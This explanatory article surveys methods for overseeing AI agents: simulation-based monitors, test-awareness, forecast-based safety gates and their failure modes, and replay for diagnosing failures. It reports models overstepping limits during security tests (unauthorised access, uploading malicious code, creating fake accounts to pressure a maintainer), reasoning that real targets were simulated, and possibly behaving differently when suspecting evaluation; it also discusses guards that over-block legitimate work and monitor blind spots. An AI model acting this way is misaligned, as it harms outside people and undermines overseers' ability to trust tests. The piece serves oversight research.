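The frontier of a resource is a counter that reaches a given number only when all lower-numbered transactions that touch the resource have finished. If transaction 7 has read a customer's order while transaction 5 is still working on it, transaction 7 has to wait. If transaction 5 then changes something that transaction 7 read, Atomix cancels transaction 7, and it has to start again from the current facts.

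The rule protects only against changes that Atomix tracks. If an employee edits the database directly, the edit has no transaction number, so the rule doesn't cover it. Mohammadi and colleagues also acknowledge that if a developer's list of the resources an action touches is incomplete, Atomix may commit a result that depends on old data. For the refund, a simple check just before payment would again catch most such cases.

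### Monitors that see only a simulation

A hand-built simulator can be an inaccurate copy from the start. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that help plan military medical evacuations. Inaccuracies matter especially in this system because its monitors read only the simulation's state, which includes a map, the location of each patient's records, the planned routes, and logs of who has authorised what.

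When the agent proposes an action, the system applies it to a shadow copy of the simulation. Three monitors then check where things are, the order of events, and what the texts contain. The system rolls back the shadow copy, and it carries out the action only if the combined verdict allows it.

The combination matters because a violation may consist of steps that are each acceptable on their own. In one example, the agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo list's free text, and then tries to send the aircraft across. A medical flight may lawfully cross the line, and an unmarked flight may lawfully carry ammunition. Only a system with data on the marking, the location and the cargo can refuse the crossing.

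Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated missions with a scripted planner that didn't know the rules. It reached a forbidden state in 77% of missions without the check and in none with it. With the check, the share of missions that delivered the patient's record fell from 100% to 85%, because the planner abandoned 60 missions in which it could not reach any permitted facility. In a much smaller test with a language model and planted malicious instructions, the check reduced violations from 6 of 12 runs to none.

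The monitors read the same simulated state that determined whether a mission counted as a violation, so differences between the simulation and the outside world could not have affected these figures. Suppose the simulation lists a hospital as covered by an agreement to share medical records, but the agreement lapsed yesterday. The trial run sends the records there and all three monitors approve, but the real transfer is unlawful. More monitors wouldn't help, because they would all read the same entry.

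Missing information can have the same effect. The researchers chose to treat any statement about an object's location as false if the simulation has no location for that object, so a record missing from the simulation never counts as being in a forbidden place.

Faults inside the system made it allow some forbidden actions and refuse some legitimate ones. Three of the tools that could put a record somewhere did not trigger the location check, so an agent could copy a record to a forbidden computer even though it could not send it there. The agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record, which left a genuine log entry for an authorisation it was not entitled to give. Two parts of the program looked up authorisations under different names, so the system refused all 33 legitimate attempts to open a data feed in one set of generated tests.

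Kekatos and colleagues fixed these faults and added a test that tries every tool that can place a record. Their claim does not cover actions that bypass the monitored interface or changes in the world that the simulation can't observe.

A complete log of a trial run can show that the system calculated correctly from its starting data, but not that the data matched the business. *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions* (2026) describes a system that tries out business changes on an isolated copy of a company's data and records every step, so that an auditor can repeat the steps and confirm the final state. To find out whether the data matched the business, someone still has to compare the simulated result with the real one after each committed action. This is a low-risk way to find errors in a simulator when actions are reversible, but an irreversible action may already have done harm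 by the time the first mismatch appears.

### Agents that suspect a test

A fixed command does the same thing in a faithful copy as in the original, unless it contains code that checks where it is running. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and its choices may depend on whether it treats the setting as real. Testing one proposed action in a copy therefore predicts that action's effects more reliably than testing a whole task predicts the agent's later behavior.

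Current models often raise the possibility that they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure doesn't show that the model believed this, or that it would have acted differently outside a test.

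Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring whether an agent's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes results that the company obtained with tools for reading a model's internal activity. In 43% of test transcripts, a judge linked signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. If suspicion makes an agent more careful, a trial with no bad behaviour exaggerates how safe the agent will be in real use.

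The opposite mistake, treating a real system as a simulation, has already affected outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

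These models had at least received false information. In a separate incident at AISI in July 2026, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

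In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in a simulation to test whether the incidents were an honest mistake about what was real. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

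Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model may have suspected it was being tested.

The sandbox has to contain the agent whatever the agent believes, and an overseer needs to verify that it does. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Trying to reach a public web address from inside the sandbox before each run would be a much easier way to detect an accidental connection. This check would not have helped AISI, where the connection was deliberate. AISI paused its highest-risk security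 tests until it had tightened its limits on internet access and begun to monitor runs as they happen, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

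## Can a model predict an action's consequences well enough to judge it?

A trial run needs a copy of whatever the action will affect. If there is no copy, as with most outside services, the overseer can use a world model, a learned model that predicts what an action will do without running it. Many world models are language models prompted to make these predictions, while others are smaller networks that developers train on recorded runs.

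A forecast is weaker evidence than a trial run because a world model relies only on its training and its input. If neither indicates that a clean-up script also deletes source code, the forecast won't include that deletion.

### A forecast and a gate

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a desktop computer or a web browser. In its main example, an agent trying to get a Python project running changes the computer's main installation of Python. The project then works, but other programs that depended on the old version break. A guard that checked only the current screen would probably approve the change, because it solves the immediate problem.

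For each proposed action, SafePred gives a language model a text description of the screen, the action, the user's task, the agent's recent steps, its current plan and a list of safety rules. The model predicts what the screen will show in the short term and how the action will affect the whole task in the long term, such as whether it will create an obstacle the agent can't undo. It then lists the rules these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.

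If the score is within a set threshold, the gate lets the action run. Otherwise it returns the action to the agent with the predicted risks and some advice, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate later steps one by one because the simulated state would drift from the real one.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to phones. It first screens the user's instruction and refuses openly harmful ones, such as a request to forward all verification codes to a stranger. For every later tap or swipe, a model receives the screenshot and the proposed action, describes the predicted next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent cannot revise the action.

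### Results from the guards' developers

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o. On WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules from 54.8% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, it raised that share from 87.0% to 99.0%. The agent also completed more tasks on both. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules, so the safety percentages depend on that judge.

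Forecasting accounts for only part of the gain. HarmonyGuard, a guard without forecasts, reached about 93% on both benchmarks. Forecasts should help most on the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, but there the agent followed the rules in 93.2% of tasks with no guard at all, which left little room for improvement. SafePred raised this to 100%, as did a general safety reminder in the prompt, but with the reminder the agent completed only 2.3% of those tasks. When Chen and colleagues had several guards label recorded steps, SafePred labeled 90.6% correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

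Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. Their risk-cost score gives 80% of the weight to high-risk tasks that the agent completes and 20% to low-risk tasks that it refuses. For an agent built on the model Qwen3-VL, the score fell from 0.347 to 0.135 with SeerGuard. The scores they report at other weights imply that SeerGuard reduced the share of high-risk tasks the agent completed from about 43% to about 13%, and increased the share of low-risk tasks it refused from almost zero to about 17%.

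A second score rewards refusing high-risk tasks and completing low-risk ones. With 80% of the weight on safety, this score rose from 0.191 to 0.596 for the same agent. With equal weights, it fell from 0.703 to 0.668 for an agent built on GPT-5.1. So whether the guard improves that agent depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a needless refusal.

On 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe, SeerGuard's model had 79.4% recall and 66.4% precision. This implies it flagged about 40% of the safe runs. If one run in a hundred were unsafe, about one in fifty flagged runs would be unsafe.

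Yu and colleagues also tested prediction separately with yes-or-no questions about the next screen. Their model answered 76.2% correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. But better prediction did not guarantee better judgement. A version of Qwen3-VL trained to predict screens, without the added safety data, answered 71.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for the original model, but identified 51.0% of unsafe runs, compared with the original's 63.7%.

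### The chance of reaching an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with statistics from past runs. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state. The software counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. In the paper's stove example, 31 of the 184 recorded moves from one state, or about 17%, led to the stove being on.

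The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The guard uses it to compute the probability that a run will ever reach an unsafe state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses the term "reachability property" for whether a system can reach a particular state and with what probability.

Let h(s) be the chance of eventually reaching harm from state s, and P(s, s′) the chance of moving from s to s′ in one step. Then:

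```
h(s) = 1                                  if s is unsafe
h(s) = 0                                  if s can never lead to an unsafe state
h(s) = sum over all s′ of P(s, s′) × h(s′)   otherwise
```

Suppose an agent is tidying up a company's cloud storage. At the start it holds a credential that works only in staging. From there, it has a 0.2 chance of picking up a credential that also works in production, a 0.1 chance of taking a step that leaves it in the start state, and a 0.7 chance of finishing safely. Holding the production credential is the risky state. From it, the agent has a 0.3 chance of deleting production data and a 0.7 chance of finishing safely. The equations give:

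```
h(risky) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
h(start) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × h(start) + 0.7 × 0
0.9 × h(start) = 0.06
h(start) = 0.06 / 0.9 ≈ 0.067
```

The risk at the start is about 6.7%. This is more than 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% because an agent that returns to the start has another chance to reach the risky state.

For a chain with many states, software solves all the equations together. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agents' runs, uses a standard matrix for this, N = (I − Q)⁻¹. Q contains the probabilities of moving between states in which the run continues, and I is the identity matrix. Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to a state before the run ends. In the storage example, an agent visits the risky state 0.22 times on average, and each visit has a 0.3 chance of leading directly to harm, so the probability of harm is again 6.7%.

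ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. In the example, that chance is 93.3% at the start and 70% in the risky state. With a 90% threshold, ProbGuard intervenes when the agent picks up the production credential, before the agent deletes anything. With a 95% threshold, it intervenes at the start of every run, although 14 runs in 15 would have ended safely.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found this tradeoff in their tests. Without a guard, a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini ended 40.63% of its tasks unsafely and completed 59.38%. When the guard used a 90% threshold and stopped the agent at every warning, unsafe outcomes fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of tasks. When the guard instead described the risk to the agent and let it choose again, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.07% and the agent completed 47.74%.

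In a driving simulator, the guard warned before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but the guard also flagged every safe run. Neither test involved purely digital work.

### What past runs can't supply

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for a formal guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the chain's true value.

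Rare harms make the shortage worse. If an agent deletes production data in one run out of a thousand, 30 runs have a 97% chance of including no deletion. ProbGuard avoids estimating the risk as zero by adding one imaginary observation for every move that the experts consider possible. But if past runs left a state 30 times and three moves are possible from it, the added observation gives a move that never occurred a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, whether its true rate is one in fifty or one in a million.

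The chain can also leave out relevant history. Two agents may both hold the production credential, one because an administrator issued it for this task and the other because it found the credential in an unrelated file. If the chosen facts don't distinguish these cases, the guard assigns them the same risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set of facts can bias the estimates and that their formal guarantee doesn't cover this error.

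*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests for missing history by checking whether adding the previous state to the current one improves predictions enough to justify a more complicated chain. It also compares the time to success predicted by the chain with the time taken in recorded runs. Chains fitted to half of the simulated runs from seven set-ups closely matched the other half. The paper leaves real traces from coding and customer-service benchmarks to future work, so it hasn't shown that agents' actual runs satisfy the assumption.

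### Three levels of involvement

The developers of these guards mostly reported how often agents behaved safely with and without a guard. That comparison doesn't show whether the forecasts were right or whether the agents used them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined these two questions separately in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*.

The study tested four agent models at three levels of world-model involvement. At the lowest level, the agent received no forecasts. At the middle level, it could ask a world model about an action but could ignore the answer. At the highest level, a gate checked each eligible action and returned any with too much predicted risk, and the agent had to submit a new proposal for another check. In the main comparison, the same model served as both agent and forecaster.

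The table gives the results on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows. The safety score starts at 100 and falls when an agent oversteps limits on tools, data or information flow. The completion score gives credit for partly finished tasks.

| Agent model | No forecasts: safety / completion | Optional forecasts: safety / completion | Mandatory gate: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
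| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The mandatory gate raised the safety score of all four models, so on digital tasks the results are more favourable than the paper's title suggests. Completion fell for three of them, by as much as 8.4 points. Optional forecasts raised safety for two models and lowered it for the other two.

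Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts in three separate comparisons, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points under the gate is not much larger than that 2-point spread. In the two additional comparisons, other models supplied Qwen's forecasts. The gate raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than half the gain in the table, while optional forecasts lowered it by 5.9 and 4.8 points.

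On IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks, the gate did worse. The share of tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini and fell for the other three models.

The gate also increased the average number of tokens per digital task from about 135,000 without forecasts to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. Household tasks took about 3.2 times as many. Most of the extra tokens come from resending the history and the rules to the world model for each proposal, then asking the agent to revise.

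Optional forecasts often changed what the agents did without making it safer. On the digital tasks, agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. After receiving one, they changed their next proposal in 88% to 95% of cases. Zhao and colleagues recorded a change from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of cases, and in none for GPT-5.6-Terra.

Some agents treated a reassuring forecast as a reason to stop checking. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast because it recognised that filing would be irreversible. The world model reported no violations and a risk score of zero. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. The case shows that a wrong "no risk" verdict can give an agent a justification for going ahead. It doesn't prove that the forecast caused the breach, since the agent might have filed the report anyway.

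### How accuracy hides missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven forecasting models on recorded runs. Each model received the history up to some point and the proposed action, then predicted whether that action or a later one would break a rule. The forecasts covered up to six actions ahead in the digital tests and up to three in the household tests.

Several models' accuracy stayed fairly steady as they forecast further ahead, but their recall fell. To see how this can happen, suppose a forecaster judges 1,000 steps, 20 of them risky. It catches 8 of the risky steps and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is 97.8% even though its recall is 40%.

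| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 8 | 12 |
| Acceptable steps | 10 | 970 |

The forecaster is right about 978 of the 1,000 steps, so its accuracy is 97.8%. Its recall is only 40%, because it misses 12 of the 20 risky steps. A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98.0%, so an overseer who chose by accuracy would choose it over the forecaster.

Recall did not decline steadily for every model. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later step directly. In the household tests, some models' recall recovered at later steps. Giving models the full safety rules, rather than rules extracted from other examples, could also improve recall.

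The results may understate how well these models would warn of a coming problem, for two reasons. First, each forecast had to match the recorded label for that exact action. If a model predicted that the agent would publish private data in its third action, and the agent published it in its fourth, the forecast counted as a false alarm. A guard doesn't need the exact step to give a useful warning. Second, the later actions depended on the agent's own choices, so the model had to guess the agent's plans as well as the environment's response.

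### Scrambled forecasts and high safety scores

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by altering it before the gate and the agent received it. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 with the real forecasts to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

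The unrelated text replaced the world model's explanation but left its risk verdict in place, so the gate could still block actions the model flagged as risky. Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that safety gains don't require faithful use of the forecast therefore applies only to the explanation. The agent no longer received the reason for a block, so it had less help finding an acceptable way to finish the task. For Qwen, the verdict was enough to preserve safety, and the explanation helped with completion. Gemini did worse on both safety and completion with unrelated text.

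A second version reversed the verdict itself, so the gate blocked actions with low predicted risk and allowed those with high. The table compares this version with the real forecasts and with feedback from running the action in a sandbox.

| Feedback to the gate and agent | Qwen: safety / completion | GLM: safety / completion | Gemini: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
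| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three models had their highest safety scores in the table with reversed forecasts. Most actions in ordinary work are harmless, so a gate that uses reversed forecasts blocks most of what the agent tries to do, and the agent breaks few rules because it does very little. Gemini had a perfect safety score but completed almost no work. A guard's safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

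In the sandbox version, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the current state, checked the outcome against the available safety rules, and used the result in place of the forecast. If wrong forecasts were the main reason for the remaining violations, this should have removed most of them. Safety scores for Qwen and GLM were about the same as with forecasts. Accurate evidence did help Gemini, whose safety score rose by 10 points and whose completion score rose slightly.

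Violations remained for all three because the sandbox verified only one action at a time. A copy can correctly show that reading a customer's file changes nothing, but not that the agent will post the file's contents publicly five steps later. The checks also covered only what the available rules could detect in the outcome. Better single-step forecasts would have the same limits, since at best they would match the sandbox result.

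### Details that decide between executing, asking and blocking

A forecast can be correct and still omit the fact needed to judge the action. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update. A world model correctly predicts that the update will install successfully, but the prediction leaves out that the update comes from an unverified source, which is the reason to block it.

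Their benchmark, SafeWebWorld, tests whether forecasts keep such details. Each of its 3,000 test cases contains a user's goal, a safety policy, a web page and a proposed action. The model has to predict the result, name the evidence relevant to safety, and choose one of three decisions. It should execute actions that the policy permits, ask when the user's authority or intention is unclear, and block actions that the policy forbids regardless of what the user says.

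People judged 3,000 predictions from ten openly available models and found 86.1% plausible. On the full test, the same models recovered only 23% to 39% of the evidence that the researchers marked as decisive. Checking only whether the predictions sounded right would not have revealed how much of this evidence the models missed.

Hu and colleagues also tested commercial models on 300 of the cases. The table shows their results next to those of two open models.

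| Model | Unsafe cases executed | "Ask" cases recognised | "Block" cases recognised | Decisive evidence recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.4% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 23.9% |
| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 11.3% | 14.6% | 87.4% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.9% | 4.9% | 82.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 14.6% | 95.5% | 31.3% |

In this sample, WebSynthesis, a model designed to simulate websites, never executed an unsafe action, but it also never recognised a case in which it should have asked the user. On the full test, it executed the action in 0.08% of the unsafe cases and again recognised none of the "ask" cases. A test that counted only unsafe executions would rank it near the top, but in use it would refuse some actions when it could have resolved the doubt by asking the user one question.

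The commercial models' figures are less certain because those models ran with different software and settings and, judging by the percentages, the sample contained only 41 "ask" cases. The benchmark also consists of constructed decisions, so its rates don't estimate how often such errors happen on live websites.

A poor forecast need not lead to a poor decision. In the table, Llama's forecasts recovered less than a quarter of the decisive evidence, but its decisions were the best overall. This was possible because the policy and the web page were also in its input. Hu and colleagues found that a forecast could not adequately replace the original context, and that adding one to the context didn't always help. A guard should therefore judge the action from the original page and policy, with the forecast as an addition at most.

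Better evidence doesn't ensure better decisions. Hu and colleagues trained Llama on security examples, which raised its evidence recovery from 23% to 88% on the full test. But its recognition of "ask" cases fell from 74% to 0.5%, because it now blocked almost everything that wasn't plainly safe. Another model, Qwen3-8B, improved on both, from 29% to 93% on evidence and from almost zero to 26% on "ask" cases.

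They then fitted a small formula that turned the two trained models' internal scores into a new decision to execute, ask or block. Its balanced accuracy (the average recall across the three decisions) was 96% on the full test. A harder test used 30 sets of three matched cases, one for each correct decision. The formula got all three right in only 9% of the sets, while the original Llama did so in 73%. The 96% may therefore reflect regularities in the benchmark more than an ability to recognise who has authorised what.

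### Limits that better models won't remove

No model, however good, can predict for every program whether it will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Many programs are still easy to predict, and an overseer doesn't need an answer for all of them. For programs that are hard to predict, a time limit works better than a forecast, because it stops the program whether or not anyone predicted how long it would run.

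Randomness also limits prediction. If two customers try to book the last seat at the same moment, the result may depend on tiny network delays, so the best possible forecast is a probability for each outcome. A world model that writes a single description of the future leaves out the other outcomes and their probabilities, even if it describes the most likely one. A guard for irreversible actions needs to account for those other outcomes too.

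Local settings that the model can't see cause a different kind of error. Suppose two companies' systems look identical in the model's input, but a storage volume serves production in one and only staging in the other. The model has to make the same forecast for both, so any definite forecast about deleting the volume will be wrong for one of them. The PocketOS agent also lacked the fact of which environment the volume served. More training can't supply that fact, but the overseer can add it to the input. Once the overseer has it, an explicit rule may be enough to block the deletion without a forecast.

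Hostile inputs can also cause wrong forecasts, as Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) show in *False Prophets*.

### Limits that better models may remove

Other weaknesses are specific to current models and guards. Forecasters may get better at noticing risks several steps ahead, keeping decisive details and recognising when to ask. None of the experiments shows a fixed limit on these abilities, and the wide differences between models suggest room for improvement.

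Average accuracy won't be enough to measure that improvement. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that a search for good actions can favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A gate that lets an agent revise its proposals may have the same effect. Suppose the agent makes up to three proposals, all risky, and the forecaster has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This figure is only an illustration, because useful feedback should make later proposals safer and real errors won't be independent. But a gate's recall on single proposals can still overstate how well it protects against repeated attempts.

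*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for forecasting by replacing the written forecast with a small network. The network keeps a compact numerical summary of the run and updates it after every step. It uses this summary and the proposed action to predict the next summary and two risks, one for immediate harm and one for harm that is building up over several steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but the predicted risk of harm building up should rise over the sequence.

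DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per check on average, compared with about 1.7 seconds for SeerGuard. In 96.3% of unsafe long runs, it intervened before the first harmful action. With live agents, it reached a safety rate of 72.9% while preserving 90.4% of their usefulness. These are the developers' own results, like those for SafePred and SeerGuard. DreamGuard's faster check is also harder to review, because its forecast is a set of numbers. A person who wants to know why it blocked an action gets a risk score but no description of the predicted harm to compare with the facts.

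## Can replaying a run show which action caused a failure?

After a run fails, the overseer can use replay to investigate which action caused the failure. Replay means restoring a recorded run to an earlier point and executing it again, either unchanged or with one step altered.

### Repeating a run and changing it

Faithful replay checks the record by repeating the run unchanged. If the results differ from the original, the record is missing something that affected the run. Counterfactual replay changes one step and lets the agent continue from there to test whether the failure depended on that step.

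Suppose the agent that refunded $198 instead of $212 for a faulty coat never opened the returns policy. A faithful replay should end with the same $198 refund. In a counterfactual replay, an investigator could restore the run to just before the refund, make the agent read the policy, and see whether it then refunds $212.

In a counterfactual test, a better outcome may have nothing to do with the altered step if even an unchanged replay drifts from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore want researchers to measure how closely a restored run matches the live one before attributing a failure to any step. They found several methods that replay altered runs, but no report of this measurement for any of them.

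### What the record has to contain

| What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including the agent's instructions and the starting state | The replay begins from a different task |
| Tool responses | A repeated query returns today's stock level, not the one the agent saw |
| Time | A return that was within the deadline is now late |
| Random choices | A simulated network fault occurs at a different step |
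| Model outputs | The agent chooses another action |

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. During a full replay, each of these returns its stored output, so the replay makes no new model calls. This works as long as each output depends only on the recorded input, which isn't true of a tool that also reads a clock or a database. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that catches such cases. If a component reads the clock, the replay fails and the error identifies the event responsible.

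Random choices are easy to miss when saving the state of a run. A program usually draws its random numbers from one long sequence, and a snapshot of its files doesn't include its place in that sequence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Five restored copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% did. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference. Comparing the copies with each other would not have exposed the fault, because they all shared it, and comparing final scores would not have either, because the scores were the same throughout.

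Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were only in printed text about when login tokens expired. But in four runs, the stored data differed even though the output and test results matched.

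Reconstructions that pass all these checks can still differ. In one case, two reconstructions matched on every check, but one still accepted a login token that the other rejected with an authentication error. The recorded run never used the token in a way that would reveal this. A counterfactual replay might, because the agent may take a path that the original run never took.

A perfect replay also does not establish that the record was true. Rhodes and Kang prove that re-executing a valid log in their scheme reproduces the original result if the program is deterministic and no undeclared input affected it. They claim only that the result is consistent with the recorded context, not that the outside world still resembles that context.

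### Why a model may not repeat its own steps

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, according to probabilities it computes. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token or by fixing the random seed. The output may still change because the computed probabilities can vary slightly between runs.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic:

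```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server groups these additions. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a model's calculations. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, September 2025) concludes, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that changes in load, and so in batch size, are the main reason nearly all model services give varying outputs for the same input.

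Such a difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but one changed token alters everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests alone and in varying batches. The two outputs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch. For an agent, that mismatch could be in the name of a file to delete.

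Horace He's remedy makes the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which rules out some of the fastest methods of calculation. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second normally and 415 in this deterministic mode, even though only one request needed it. LLM-42 instead generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of fixed size, and rolls back whenever the two results differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the model always receives input of the same shape.

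In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) have since greatly reduced how much determinism slows a server. They showed that changing only the server's load altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their system keeps the fast calculations but stops the server from choosing among them according to the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

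These methods help only those who control the server. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests, with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company, none of four comparable calls reproduced its earlier output. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. Hosted models also change over time, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another recorder, treats rerunning an old prompt a month later as a new experiment. The dependable way to repeat a hosted model's steps is to store its outputs when it first produces them.

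A counterfactual replay has to generate new steps after the changed one, because the stored outputs don't include the agent's response to a situation it never faced. The new steps vary between runs, so a single success or failure proves little. The investigator has to repeat the continuation and compare success rates.

### Labels of the decisive step

Most benchmarks of failure diagnosis use labels instead of replaying runs. A person or a model reads the transcript of a failed run and marks the decisive step, and a diagnosis counts as correct if it matches that label. The decisive step is often defined as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but someone who only reads the transcript has to imagine that correction.

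Different labelling rules can also lead to different answers. Suppose the coat agent skipped the policy at step 5 and issued the wrong refund at step 40. Under the labelling instructions in *SearchAuditor* (2026), annotators choose the step that set the wrong course, even if the agent could have recovered later, so they would choose step 5. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the step that made the goal unreachable. If the shop can still pay the missing $14, the run may have no such step.

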